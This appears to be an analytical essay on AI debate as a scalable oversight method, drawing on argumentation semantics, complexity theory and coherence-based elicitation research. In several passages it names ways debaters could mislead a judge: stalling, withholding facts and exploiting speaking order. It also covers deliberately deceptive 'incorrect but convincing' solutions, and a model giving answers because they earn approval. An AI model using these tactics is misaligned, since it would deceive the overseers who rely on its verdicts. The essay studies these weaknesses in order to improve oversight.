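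A computer can check whether a debater has a winning strategy. Jha and colleagues turn a debate into a model whose states record whose turn it is, the last argument and the attacks seen so far. They write the winning condition as a formula in a logic for reasoning about strategies, roughly "the proponent has a strategy that succeeds whatever the opponent does". A program called a model checker then tests whether the model satisfies the formula. The same model works for several semantics, because only the formula changes. But the method first needs a finite list of all the arguments and attacks. In AI debate nobody has that list, and the debaters are there to discover what belongs on it.

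Caminada describes a version of the preferred game, modeled on Socratic questioning, in which a single discussion can prove as much as a strategy. One player states an argument she accepts. A questioner names an argument that attacks it and asks why she rejects the attacking argument, and she replies with an argument that defeats the attacking one. The questioner may return to any of her earlier statements but may not ask the same question twice. The first player loses if she has no answer or ends up both accepting and rejecting the same argument.

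Caminada works through this on the framework with a ring of three and two witnesses. A player who defends the second inspector has to say why she rejects the first, and answers that the first inspector never came. She can give the same answer when asked why she rejects the witness who says otherwise, which leaves the questioner with nothing more to ask. A player who defends the third inspector rejects the second because of the first, but the questioner then points out that the third inspector attacks the first. To keep her reply, the player would have to reject the third inspector's report, which she set out to defend.

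When the questioner runs out of questions, the player has answered every attack on every statement she made, so her statements form an admissible set. One discussion is enough to show this because it covered every objection. Few AI debates come close to covering every objection, because they stop after a fixed number of turns, and the stopping point can change who wins.

### The rule behind a judge's verdict

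A debate transcript looks like a tree. Each statement replies to an earlier one, so the replies cannot form a cycle. If the transcript were the framework, all four semantics would therefore give the same verdict.

However, the same argument can appear in a transcript many times. When B and C attack each other, a debate about A can run A, B, C, B, C and so on for as long as the rules permit. A judge who counts each turn as a new argument will side with whoever spoke last, while one who sees the second B as a repetition has to decide whether repeating it is fair or pointless. The judge is applying the grounded standard if the opponent may repeat B but the proponent may not repeat C, and the preferred standard if C counts as a final answer to B.

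Setting the burden of proof also implicitly chooses a rule. A drug regulator might reasonably say that a claim fails unless it overcomes every objection, so a tie counts against the drug. A committee deciding which hypotheses deserve a second trial might accept any claim that someone can defend. In the tied drug case, the regulator would reject A and the committee would fund it, even though they could agree about every argument and every attack.

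In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge has to name a winner even when the debate is tied. Dung's definitions don't favor {A, C} over {B} or the reverse, so the judge has to draw on something else, such as a prior opinion or the debaters' style. If a developer uses the verdict as a training signal, the winner of a tied debate gets the same reward as a debater who refuted the other side.

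*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that can leave a disagreement unresolved. It gives an AI agent several memories of the same events, each kept by a model with a different focus. When asked whether renewing a client's contract at a discount was a success, the model focused on relationships answers yes and the model focused on finance answers no. The models then attack one another's answers, and a program computes the grounded extension. If all the answers attack each other, the extension is empty, and the user sees the disagreement instead of a winner.

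An instruction such as "pick the more convincing side" doesn't specify how to treat repetition, burden of proof or ties. The judge still has to deal with them, and so applies an unstated rule that the overseer doesn't know.

### How much an opponent adds to a judge's computing power

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to measure how much a second debater adds to what a judge can decide. They assumed a judge who can carry out any calculation whose number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. With an adviser who supplies an answer and evidence for it, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If two debaters argue against each other for a polynomial number of turns, and both play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the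 class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a contest. For example, the conditions "x or y" and "not x or not y" have a solution, and an adviser can easily show this by giving one, such as x true and y false. In the contest, Alice chooses x, and then Bob, who wants the conditions to fail, chooses y. Bob always wins by copying Alice's choice, because one of the conditions fails whenever x and y are equal. Deciding whether Alice can force a win in a long puzzle of this kind, with the players choosing in turn, is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. The two sides debate this question by playing the contest, and the judge checks the final values against the conditions.

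The judge sees one line of play, not a full strategy. The verdict is correct because a perfect player who has a winning strategy will use it. This is the same gap between one won debate and a winning strategy, and the theorem closes it by assuming perfect play. (Debaters with limited computing power may fail to find the winning moves.)

Questions about acceptance mostly need less than this, provided that someone has already drawn the whole framework.

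| Question about a known finite framework | Complexity | What settles it for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument in the grounded extension? | polynomial time | the marking procedure |
| Is it in some preferred extension? | NP-complete | an adviser who shows an admissible set containing it |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete | a critic who shows a stable extension without it, if there is one |
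| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP | an objection and a reply |

Only the last row requires two opposing speakers. The objector presents an admissible set, and the defender tries to enlarge it into an admissible set that contains the argument being tested. If the defender can always do so, the argument is in every preferred extension. With the two analysis teams, the defender can answer {a} with {a, d} and {b} with {b, d}, so d passes. In the tied drug case, the objector defeats A immediately by presenting {B}, because no admissible set contains both A and B.

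According to Zhang and Liu, deciding whether preferred and stable semantics agree on a given framework is also Π₂ᵖ-complete. A judge therefore has no quick general test for whether the choice between those two rules will matter.

So on a finished framework, an opponent doesn't help determine grounded acceptance, and a single adviser is enough for credulous acceptance. For either kind of acceptance, an opponent helps by supplying arguments and attacks that the framework is missing.

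Real disputes may also have no finished framework, because people can keep producing new arguments. Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, study infinite frameworks in which each argument has a finite list of attackers that a computer can produce. If an argument is in the grounded extension, a finite search will confirm it, but no general method will always show that an argument is outside it. For preferred extensions, a finite search can show that an argument belongs to none of them, but it cannot always confirm that an argument belongs to one, because some successful defenses go on forever. Deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension appears to be harder than either problem. A debate that ends can therefore establish that an argument is in the grounded extension, but it cannot always establish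 that an argument is in a preferred one.

### Programs that compute the verdict

In several systems from 2026, language models write the arguments and identify the attacks, and a program then uses a formula to work out what to accept. This makes the rule explicit and shows how often it matters in practice.

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to negotiating software requirements. Agents that represent safety, efficiency and other concerns propose requirements, criticize one another's and refine their own. For a self-driving car, the safety agent proposed allowing 500 milliseconds to verify the sensor data. The efficiency agent objected that the car has only 30 milliseconds to plan, and the safety agent revised its proposal to a fast check followed by a thorough one. Across five projects, the resulting graphs had no cycles, so the grounded and preferred extensions were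 identical. They contained an average of 12.4 out of 20.4 arguments.

Cheng and colleagues then added a round in which conflicts could arise between separate negotiations. This produced only one or two mutual attacks per project, but the grounded extension shrank to 9.6 arguments and the preferred extension grew to 13.4. The accepted requirements satisfied 78.3% of the applicable regulatory clauses under grounded semantics and 86.2% under preferred semantics. In the car project, the fast check conflicted with a limit on power use. Under grounded semantics, the system left out both and flagged the gap for a person. Under preferred semantics, with safety ranked first, it kept the fast check and put off the power limit.

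The original graphs had no cycles because of how the system recorded attacks. A refinement attacks the criticism it responds to, and the criticism never attacks back, so a critic who finds the refinement inadequate has to say so in a new argument. A language model could also propose attacks between negotiations, but to screen out doubtful ones, the system kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.85, and none qualified. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.50, the car project gained 18 attacks, cycles appeared, and the two semantics gave different results, so the threshold determined whether the choice of semantics mattered.

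*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses the grounded extension to sort evidence for fact-checking. One model finds passages that contradict each other, another scores their credibility, and the more credible passage attacks the less credible one. One question was whether a spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the body of the same report attributed the tear to vomiting. The body scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so it attacked the headline, and the final model correctly answered no.

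In this system, passages only attack less credible ones, so there are no cycles and the four semantics agree. But two contradictory passages with equal scores do not attack each other, so the grounded extension can include both. If they did attack each other, it would include neither unless another passage broke the tie. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage for 73% to 94% of the questions, depending on the dataset. In those cases, it did not help the final model tell good evidence from bad.

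Other systems, called graded semantics, replace "in" and "out" with numbers. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which attackers lower and supporters raise. In DF-QuAD, a common version, the final score of an argument with attackers but no supporters is its base score multiplied by (1 − s) for each attacker of strength s.

If all three arguments in the chain C → B → A have a base score of 0.5, C stays at 0.5 because nothing attacks it. B falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and A falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. All four of Dung's semantics accept A because C defeats B completely. In the graded version, B still weakens A, so a judge who requires a score of at least 0.5, as Han and colleagues do, rejects the claim that the drug works. A would return to 0.5 only if C had a strength of 1. The verdict depends on the base scores as well as the attacks, and the base scores usually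 come from a language model.

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a graded tree of arguments for each answer that a group of models proposes, and selects the answer with the highest final score. It can also delete one arrow and recompute the scores, which shows an overseer which objection or reply the result depended on. Using three copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ARGORA correctly answered 88.2% of a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 82.4% for a majority vote of three answers to a similar prompt. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it scored 45.0% and the vote scored 45.9%. Switching to another graded semantics raised ARGORA's score on the science questions to 48.0%, about six more right answers. But Jin and colleagues chose that semantics by looking at the correct answers, so an overseer could not have known to use it.

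Han and colleagues tested graded semantics on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions. A language model that read the material directly was right 74.4% of the time. ArgLLM, an earlier system that generates its own arguments for and against a claim and then scores them, was right 65.7% of the time. Han and colleagues' method, which builds arguments from what each speaker said, reached 78.4%. However, it took its starting score for the main claim from another model that had read the debate and was right 77.0% of the time. With a neutral starting score, the method reached 74.8%, so most of its lead over direct reading came from the other model's estimate. When that estimate was confident, weighing the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The questions were also mainly about who prevailed, which can differ from who was right.

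All of these results depend on whether the models drew the arrows correctly, which Sadowski and Chudziak call the central open problem for their system. Few projects check this. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested a language model as a reviewer of argument graphs, using hand-made graphs of 112 short texts. The model found nearly all the planted structural faults, such as missing fields and circular support. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it changed its verdict on 6.2% of them when shown the same input again.

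False objections were more than twice as common for graphs that contained an undercutting argument. One of the reviewer's mistakes was to treat such an argument as support for the one it attacks. In the drug example, this would mean counting the missing blinding as a reason to believe the drug works.

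## Is debate only a way of making a model's answers more coherent?

If debate were only a way of finding the most coherent answers, the choice of judge, the burden of proof and the rules about repetition would matter much less. Qiu and colleagues argue that several methods for improving language models without outside feedback are searches for coherence, and they call debate "an exact instance". With a small correction, their claim holds for two models that keep writing likely replies to each other, but it does not cover the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which a judge picks a winner and the debaters learn to win.

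### Coherence as a joint probability

Suppose an overseer has a list of questions and one proposed answer to each. A model gives the probability of the first answer alone, then of the second answer given the first, then of the third given the first two, and so on. The coherence of the list, χ, is the sum of the logarithms:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

If the model follows the laws of probability, the order of the questions makes no difference, and χ is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Real language models follow these laws only roughly, because the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions. Coherence is never above zero, and its negative is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using a code optimized for the model's probabilities. The most coherent answers are therefore also the most compressible.

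Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two questions: which sauce someone uses on burgers, and which they use for fries. Leaving out some tiny probabilities, the model's beliefs are:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is the least likely answer to either question alone, with a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.35 for each alternative. A model that answers the questions separately might therefore choose mustard and ketchup, a pair with joint probability 0.175 and coherence −2.51. Mayo for both is the most coherent pair, with joint probability 0.3 and coherence −1.74.

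Which pair of answers is more accurate depends on the measure. If the table describes real customers, answering mayo twice gets both questions right 30% of the time, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of questions answered correctly, and by that measure mustard and ketchup score 35% and mayo twice scores 30%. So a model's most coherent answers can get fewer questions right than less coherent ones, even when its beliefs are perfectly accurate.

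### Searching for coherent answers

A hundred questions with three possible answers each allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, far too many to compare. Qiu and colleagues use a standard method called Gibbs sampling instead:

1. Start with any answer to each question.
2. Pick one question at random and erase its answer.
3. Draw a new answer from the model's probabilities, given all the other current answers.
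4. Go back to step 2.

A setting called β controls how strongly step 3 favors likely answers. The program raises each probability to the power β and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the long run, it visits each combination in proportion to its joint probability raised to the power β. In the sauce example, the mayo pair comes up 30% of the time when β is 1 and 79% when β is 5.

The search can take a very long time to converge. If it starts at mustard and ketchup, it never reaches mayo, because the table gives mayo zero probability when the other answer is ketchup. The convergence theorem therefore requires that the search can get from any combination to any other. If the zeros in the table were 0.001, with the four entries of 0.175 lowered to match, a new burger answer would be mayo about once in 350 draws at β = 1 and about once in 300 billion at β = 5. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge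 this difficulty and recommend a moderate β.

Internal coherence maximization, the labeling algorithm of Wen and colleagues, is a closely related method. It starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if the overall score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it recover from a bad start.

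Wen and colleagues then trained models from the Llama 3 family on the labels. On judging solutions to school math problems, the models reached 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% after training on the correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On a third task, telling which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right about 60% of the time, and the model reached about 80% with either the algorithm's labels or the correct ones. These results are the best evidence that fitting a model's answers together can draw out knowledge that human labelers lack.

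The algorithm's main score measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier answers. The mayo pair gets a perfect 0 on the main score because each answer makes the other certain. It would still get 0 if its joint probability were only 1% and the four other pairs split the remaining 99% equally. Its coherence would then be −6.64, compared with −2.01 for each of the other pairs. So two answers can fully support each other even when both are very unlikely. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar worry about circular support, but they expect the two scores to agree when there are many loosely related questions.

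### Debate as a search over two questions

Qiu and colleagues treat debate as Gibbs sampling by reducing it to two questions about a claim: why it is correct and why it is incorrect. A different model answers each question. Each model then rewrites its argument given the other's, just as step 3 redraws one answer given the rest. The paper's Proposition 4.4 states that the pair of arguments converges to the distribution that favors coherent pairs.

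Debate can make a model's answers more coherent. A debater writing alone may say only that a trial showed improvement, without anticipating the objection that the trial was unblinded. After reading the objection, the debater can revise the case to mention an audit that addresses it. Qiu and colleagues compare the end point of this process to reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person no longer has reason to revise their principles in light of their judgments about cases, or the reverse.

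However, the proof of the proposition has a gap. In the algorithm in Qiu and colleagues' appendix, both sides write at once, each replying to what the other wrote in the previous round. They state that the proof for ordinary Gibbs sampling is "agnostic to this difference", but that proof relies on each step changing at most one answer, and here both can change in the same step.

Suppose, for example, that each side can argue about either blinding or dosage. The probability is 0.45 that both argue about blinding, 0.45 that both argue about dosage, and 0.05 for each of the two mismatches. If the debaters take turns, each reply has a 90% chance of being on the same subject as the argument it answers, so the current pair matches 90% of the time, consistent with the proposition.

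If the proponent and opponent write at the same time, the opponent answers the proponent's old argument while the proponent is replacing it. The debate splits into two conversations. One consists of the proponent's first argument, the opponent's second, the proponent's third and so on, and the other consists of the remaining arguments. The current pair contains one argument from each conversation, and nothing keeps the two conversations on the same subject. A pair that starts matched has an 82% chance of matching after one round, 55% after five, and 50% in the long run. Raising β slows the drift but doesn't change the long-run chance. In general, the probability of a pair tends toward the product of its two arguments' separate probabilities, which doesn't reflect how well the arguments fit together.

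Having the debaters take turns, as in the original debate game, fixes the proposition. But the fixed version still describes debaters who write likely replies, which are often not the replies that win. Suppose a model's probabilities for the next objection to the drug are 0.6 for its cost, 0.3 for the small sample and 0.1 for the lack of blinding, and only the blinding objection would change the judge's mind. A debater that has learned to win would raise that objection every time, while one that samples its reply from the model would raise it one time in ten at β = 1 and about one time in 8,000 at β = 5.

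The search also produces a pair of arguments and a single score for the whole pair. It doesn't determine which argument defeats the other, and defensibility depends on that. Two debaters who recite the familiar points for and against a drug may form a very coherent pair but teach the judge nothing new.

Qiu and colleagues could reply that any model can supply the probabilities, including one already trained to win debates before a judge. That model's likely replies would be strong, and the search would find them. But the judge's verdicts would have shaped the model before the search began, and a theory of the search does not explain what those verdicts contributed. The reduction fits better with the looser kind of "debate" that has no judge.

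In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) go further and do without a second speaker. They take a model's internal states while it decides whether a statement is true, translate each state into a leaning toward "true" or "false", and treat these leanings as arguments that support or attack one another. They then combine the arguments using a graded semantics. The result matched a 13-billion-parameter model's decisions up to 97% of the time, and strong disagreement in the middle layers was a sign that the answer was wrong. This can help an overseer, but it measures one model's internal agreement, since no part of the model is rewarded for refuting another.

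### The experiments on coherence

Qiu and colleagues tested coherence as a way to detect dishonest answers and as a way to improve a model, but neither experiment included a debate.

In the first experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve small groups of related problems in applied mathematics, either honestly or with instructions to write solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored the solutions in two ways. The first score, the sum of the log-probabilities that the small model gave each solution separately, was higher for the deceptive solutions. The second, which measured how much more likely the solutions were together than separately, was higher for the honest ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a false solution must leave out true statements that would expose it, so it fits poorly with other work on the same topic.

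This is encouraging for oversight, because the small model could not have followed the mathematics. But the second score is coherence minus the total of the separate log-probabilities, not coherence itself. The deceptive solutions had a higher total and a lower second score, so their coherence could have been higher or lower than that of the honest solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a search for the most coherent solutions would pick the honest ones. The first score is also a weak stand-in for a judge, since it measures how expected the text is, not whether the solution is right. Qiu and colleagues caution that deception a model is instructed to produce may differ from deception that arises naturally or through training.

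In the second experiment, a model with one billion parameters answered 100 school math problems. In each of 40 rounds, a program put a random 25 of the model's current answers into its prompt as examples, and the model answered the other 75 questions again. Accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, rose from 24.86% to 35.58%. On 200 separate questions, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

The gain is real, but it may have little to do with coherence. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% on the full set of problems with a different prompt, so the search may have recovered an ability that better prompting also brings out. The version closest to true Gibbs sampling, which kept 85 answers as examples and redrew 15, gained least. It reached only 27.72%, though it also redrew far fewer answers over the 40 rounds. In preliminary runs, the search sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of poor answers.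 To limit this, Qiu and colleagues generated each new answer from either the current prompt or the initial one, with equal probability. Even so, the average run peaked at 45.90% around round 20 and then fell, and an overseer without the correct answers would not know when to stop.

A smaller experiment illustrates how answers can become more coherent while getting worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as one from someone who had just lost their job, and a program ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling on the answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. The answer about photosynthesis, for example, included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and they measured style rather than correctness, but the answers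 still became more alike in a way unrelated to truth.

### Coherent falsehoods

A conspiracy theory can be free of contradictions, and each part may make the others more likely. Qiu and colleagues respond that the search starts with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so a set of answers that conflicts with well-established facts should have low coherence from the start. They also expect models that reason better to detect deeper conflicts. Their example is the defense of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights.

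They require only that the complete set of true answers be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model's own probabilities, not that the model give the truth the highest probability on every question. This condition doesn't guarantee that a search for the most coherent answers will find the truth. Suppose a model gives a popular myth probability 0.4, the truth 0.3, and each of three other accounts 0.1. The truth takes 1.74 bits to describe and an average draw takes 2.05, so the condition holds. The myth takes only 1.32 bits, so it is the most coherent account and the search will choose it.

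Their theorems do offer protection against this, but only with the help of some correct labels. One theorem limits the gap between accuracy on N randomly chosen labeled questions and accuracy on all the questions. With confidence 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

If a set of answers takes 50 bits to describe and there are 1,000 labeled questions, the gap is at most 23 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the answers take 500 bits, the limit is 71 points, which is nearly useless. With no labeled questions, the theorem gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a model's earlier training can replace labels, and offer an informal argument rather than a proof.

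They acknowledge other limits. Another of their theorems shows that using a pretrained model's probabilities gives the best value for one lower bound on accuracy, but a method with the best bound can still do worse than other methods in ordinary cases. They did not compare coherence with other ways of discouraging overfitting, and they tested it on few benchmarks.

Later work has also weakened the evidence from internal coherence maximization. In the post *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), including Qiu, found that much simpler methods close most of the gap to training on correct labels. When the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, showing the model one example with a random label came within a percentage point of showing it several correctly labeled ones. So part of what looked like discovering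 the truth may just have been the model learning what kind of answer the task called for.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results with the published code. On the same task, the accuracy of the algorithm's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. They suspect that some of the success on common misconceptions came from leaked information about the correct labels. The consistency rule used those labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label, so a model that recognized one obviously false answer could get the others right without judging them.

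All of these tests used tasks on which truth is prominent to the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes harder tasks. In one, the prompt for a math problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most of the unsupervised methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another, the models labeled statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the labels from nearly every method followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy.

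The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which had no correct answer, as about mathematics. Overseers can easily miss such failures, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check the labels against, and labels that follow political leaning can be just as coherent as true ones. The researchers did not test internal coherence maximization, but did test a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

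### Can a closed system learn by talking to itself?

A more general objection is that two copies of a model cannot learn anything about the world by talking to each other. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) accept in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model cannot create information it does not already have. They explain that a model can still improve because it is often better at checking answers than at producing them, so it can use its own checks to make its good answers more likely.

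The objection rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount, in bits, by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a trial was equally likely to have been blinded or not, so learning which is true provides one bit. A model that has read about the trial recalls this correctly 90% of the time, so its memory carries 0.53 bits. If it passes its answer to a second copy, which reverses the answer 10% of the time, the second copy's report is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Further retelling can lose more information but can't restore any.

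Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the inequality to debates among copies of a language model. The theorem concerns E, the set of documents supplied as evidence, and it makes four assumptions:

- The agents share the same parameters.
- They receive E once, at the start.
- Each round depends only on the outputs of the round before.
- The procedure treats the agents symmetrically when combining their outputs.

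Under these conditions, each round of outputs carries no more information about E than the round before. Using different models does not raise this limit if no new evidence comes in. The outcome of a vote among K options carries at most log₂ K bits, so a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, however much evidence there was.

Shin measured the effect by splitting each model's reasoning into single claims and checking whether the supplied documents supported them. On 300 scientific claims, one form of debate kept 88% of the original accuracy, while the support score fell by 43%, from about 0.35 to 0.20. With majority voting, the support score fell to 0.006, though a vote leaves little reasoning to score. A procedure that went back to the documents in each round kept 98% of the original score. These results suggest that reasoning can become less grounded in the documents even when the verdicts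 are correct. However, the support score does not measure mutual information, the quantity in the theorem.

Shin argues that the theorem undermines proposals to use debate for oversight, but most such debates don't meet its conditions. The debaters in the experiment by Khan and colleagues could go back to the story and quote from it throughout. A debate transcript also usually keeps the earlier turns. When it does, the information about E in the whole transcript cannot fall from one round to the next, even if nobody looks at the documents again. The theorem is also about E rather than the truth, so a debate could preserve all the information in E and still mislead the judge if E includes a false audit report.

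More importantly, the theorem compares the information in the debaters' outputs from one round to the next, not what a judge knows before and after the debate. A judge who has no idea whether the trial was blinded, and who hears only the second copy's report, gains 0.32 bits even though the exchange between the copies lost 0.21. The inequality does mean that the judge cannot learn more from the debaters than they and their sources hold, but that can be far more than the judge already knows. A judge with limited computing power can also gain from having the debaters work something out, even if every premise was already available.

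If the judge could trust the first copy to report what it remembers, it would be better to skip the exchange and accept that copy's statement, which would provide 0.53 bits. But if the copy would call the trial blinded regardless of what it remembers, because that answer earns approval, its statement gives the judge no information. An opponent might expose this by pointing to a detail that the judge can check. The data-processing inequality allows for this, but it doesn't determine whether the opponent will find such a detail or whether the judge will believe it.

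## When do the order and length of a debate change its result?

The arguments in a finished argumentation framework have no order, so its extensions are the same no matter who spoke first. Debaters present these arguments one at a time, and if the debate stops too early, the verdict can depend on which arguments they had time to make. Even if they make every argument, the debate can end in a tie, and a judge may break it in favor of whoever spoke last.

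### A chain cut short

Suppose each new argument about the drug attacks only the argument before it:

| Replies so far | Latest argument | Does A stand? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A: the drug works because a trial showed improvement | yes |
| 1 | B: the trial was unblinded | no |
| 2 | C: an auditor found the blinding intact | yes |
| 3 | The auditor works for the manufacturer | no |
| 4 | The auditor left that job ten years before the trial | yes |

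Nothing attacks the latest argument, so the marking procedure accepts it, rejects the one before it, accepts the one before that, and so on back to A. The opening claim is therefore accepted if the number of replies is even and rejected if it is odd. C makes A acceptable again by defeating A's attacker. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (2023), which develops a formal language for modeling debates, uses the standard term "reinstatement" for this effect.

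Letting the number of replies decide the result does no harm if the debate runs until nobody has anything to add, because that number then depends on what arguments exist. But if the rules fix the number of turns, the rules can decide the verdict. When both debaters get the same number of turns and use them all, the total number of arguments is even. One of them is A itself, so the number of replies is odd. In a pure chain, A therefore falls and the second speaker wins, whether or not the drug works.

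Real debates are rarely pure chains, because a speaker can raise several objections at once or go back to an earlier point. A judge may also discount a claim made in the last turn because nobody had a chance to answer it, but then has to guess what the answer would have been.

### Order after every argument is out

In *An action language-based formalisation of an abstract argumentation framework*, Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues (2024) added speaking order to Dung's frameworks. In their system, a newly stated argument starts out accepted. The system then updates every argument stated so far, one step at a time. An accepted argument becomes undecided if it has an attacker that is not out, and an undecided argument goes out if an accepted argument attacks it. Two other rules move arguments back toward acceptance, also one step at a time, when their attackers lose status. Munro and colleagues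 prove that the updates always end and that the accepted arguments then form a complete extension.

A framework without cycles has only one complete extension, so the speaking order doesn't change the verdict once all the arguments have been presented. An earlier paper by Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues (2023), *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System*, covered only this case.

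When arguments attack each other in a cycle, the result depends on how the system treats the newest argument. In the tied drug case, where B and C attack each other, the rules above leave A, B and C undecided in any order. Munro and colleagues also define a version that updates the newest argument last. If the debaters state A, B and C in that order, C defeats B before the system reviews C. C then has no remaining attacker, so C and A are in. If the opponent now repeats B, it defeats C and A in the same way. In this version, every complete extension is the outcome of some speaking order, and Munro and colleagues suggest that a debater could look for an order that leads to the desired one.

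A judge who breaks ties in favor of the latest speaker behaves like this second version. A judge who accepts only the grounded extension avoids the problem, because each framework has exactly one. But stopping the debate early can still change that judge's result, because the framework is then incomplete.

### Debates in which each side reveals facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied how early is too early. They found Dung's frameworks less suited to this, because the frameworks take the arguments as given and don't connect them to the state of the world. In their own model, called feature debate, a list of facts, or features, describes the world:

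1. Both debaters see all the facts. The judge knows only how likely each possible world is.
2. Each debater answers a question with a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's answer.
3. A randomly chosen debater starts, and they take turns revealing one fact each until both have revealed N facts.
4. The judge updates by the rules of probability, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

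If the debaters give answers a₁ and a₂ and the judge's final belief is b, the first debater scores |b − a₂| − |b − a₁| and the second scores the negative of that. The debaters never lie about a fact, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. A debate promotes truth if the best strategies always lead to the true answer.

The judge reasons correctly except in one respect, which is to treat the facts as though nobody had selected them.

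If the answer depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one round fewer, the judge's belief can end up far from the truth. Suppose a trial is sound only if it passed six checks, and it passed all six. The judge initially gives each check an independent 50% chance of having been passed. The honest debater reveals one passed check per round, while the opponent reveals nothing relevant. The judge's belief that the trial was sound is 50% after five rounds and 100% after six. If the judge had initially given each check only a 1% chance, the belief after five rounds would be 1%. In a five-round debate, both debaters would then do best to answer 1%, although the true answer is 100%.

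The opponent in this example gains an advantage just by withholding relevant facts. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs many facts to make its case and the other needs none.

For some questions, a short debate is enough to get close to the right answer. Kovařík and Carey consider a version of debate in which each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the answer can vary by at most 1 overall, they prove that the error is at most about 0.19 after ten rounds and 0.06 after 21, even though there are infinitely many features.

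### Oscillation and stalling

Kovařík and Carey also describe questions on which the judge keeps changing sides. Suppose ten clerks copied a yes-or-no result one after another and each reversed it, so the final copy is correct. The judge thinks each clerk had a 1% chance of reversing the result. The judge first puts the chance that the final copy is wrong at 9%. This rises to 92% when the judge learns of one reversal, drops to 7% after a second and rises to 93% after a third. The judge is confident at every stage, so the judge's confidence doesn't show that the debate has gone on long enough.

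In a four-round debate about the clerks, the last speaker can leave the judge more than 90% confident in whichever answer that speaker prefers, by either revealing another reversal or mentioning something irrelevant. The debate must run ten rounds before one debater can reveal all ten reversals alone.

A debater can also stall by raising facts that the other side has to explain. Suppose one debater reveals that a freezer holding the drug broke down, and the judge loses most of their confidence in the trial. The other debater has to use a turn to explain that the staff had already moved the drug to another freezer. Both facts are true, but together they give the judge no reason to change their original view of the trial. If the explanation takes five turns, the first debater has used up five of the opponent's turns with one sentence.

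Comparing the results when each debater speaks last is a partial test for such failures. Suppose that, with both debaters playing perfectly, the judge's final belief is 0.8 when the debater arguing for a high number speaks last and 0.2 when the other does. The true answer must be at least 0.3 away from one of those beliefs, so the worst-case error is at least 0.3. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate is probably far from promoting truth if reversing the order changes the payoffs much. But a debate can also fail when the order makes no difference. In the example of the six checks, the judge ends a five-round debate with the same wrong belief in either order.

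### Can a debate go on too long?

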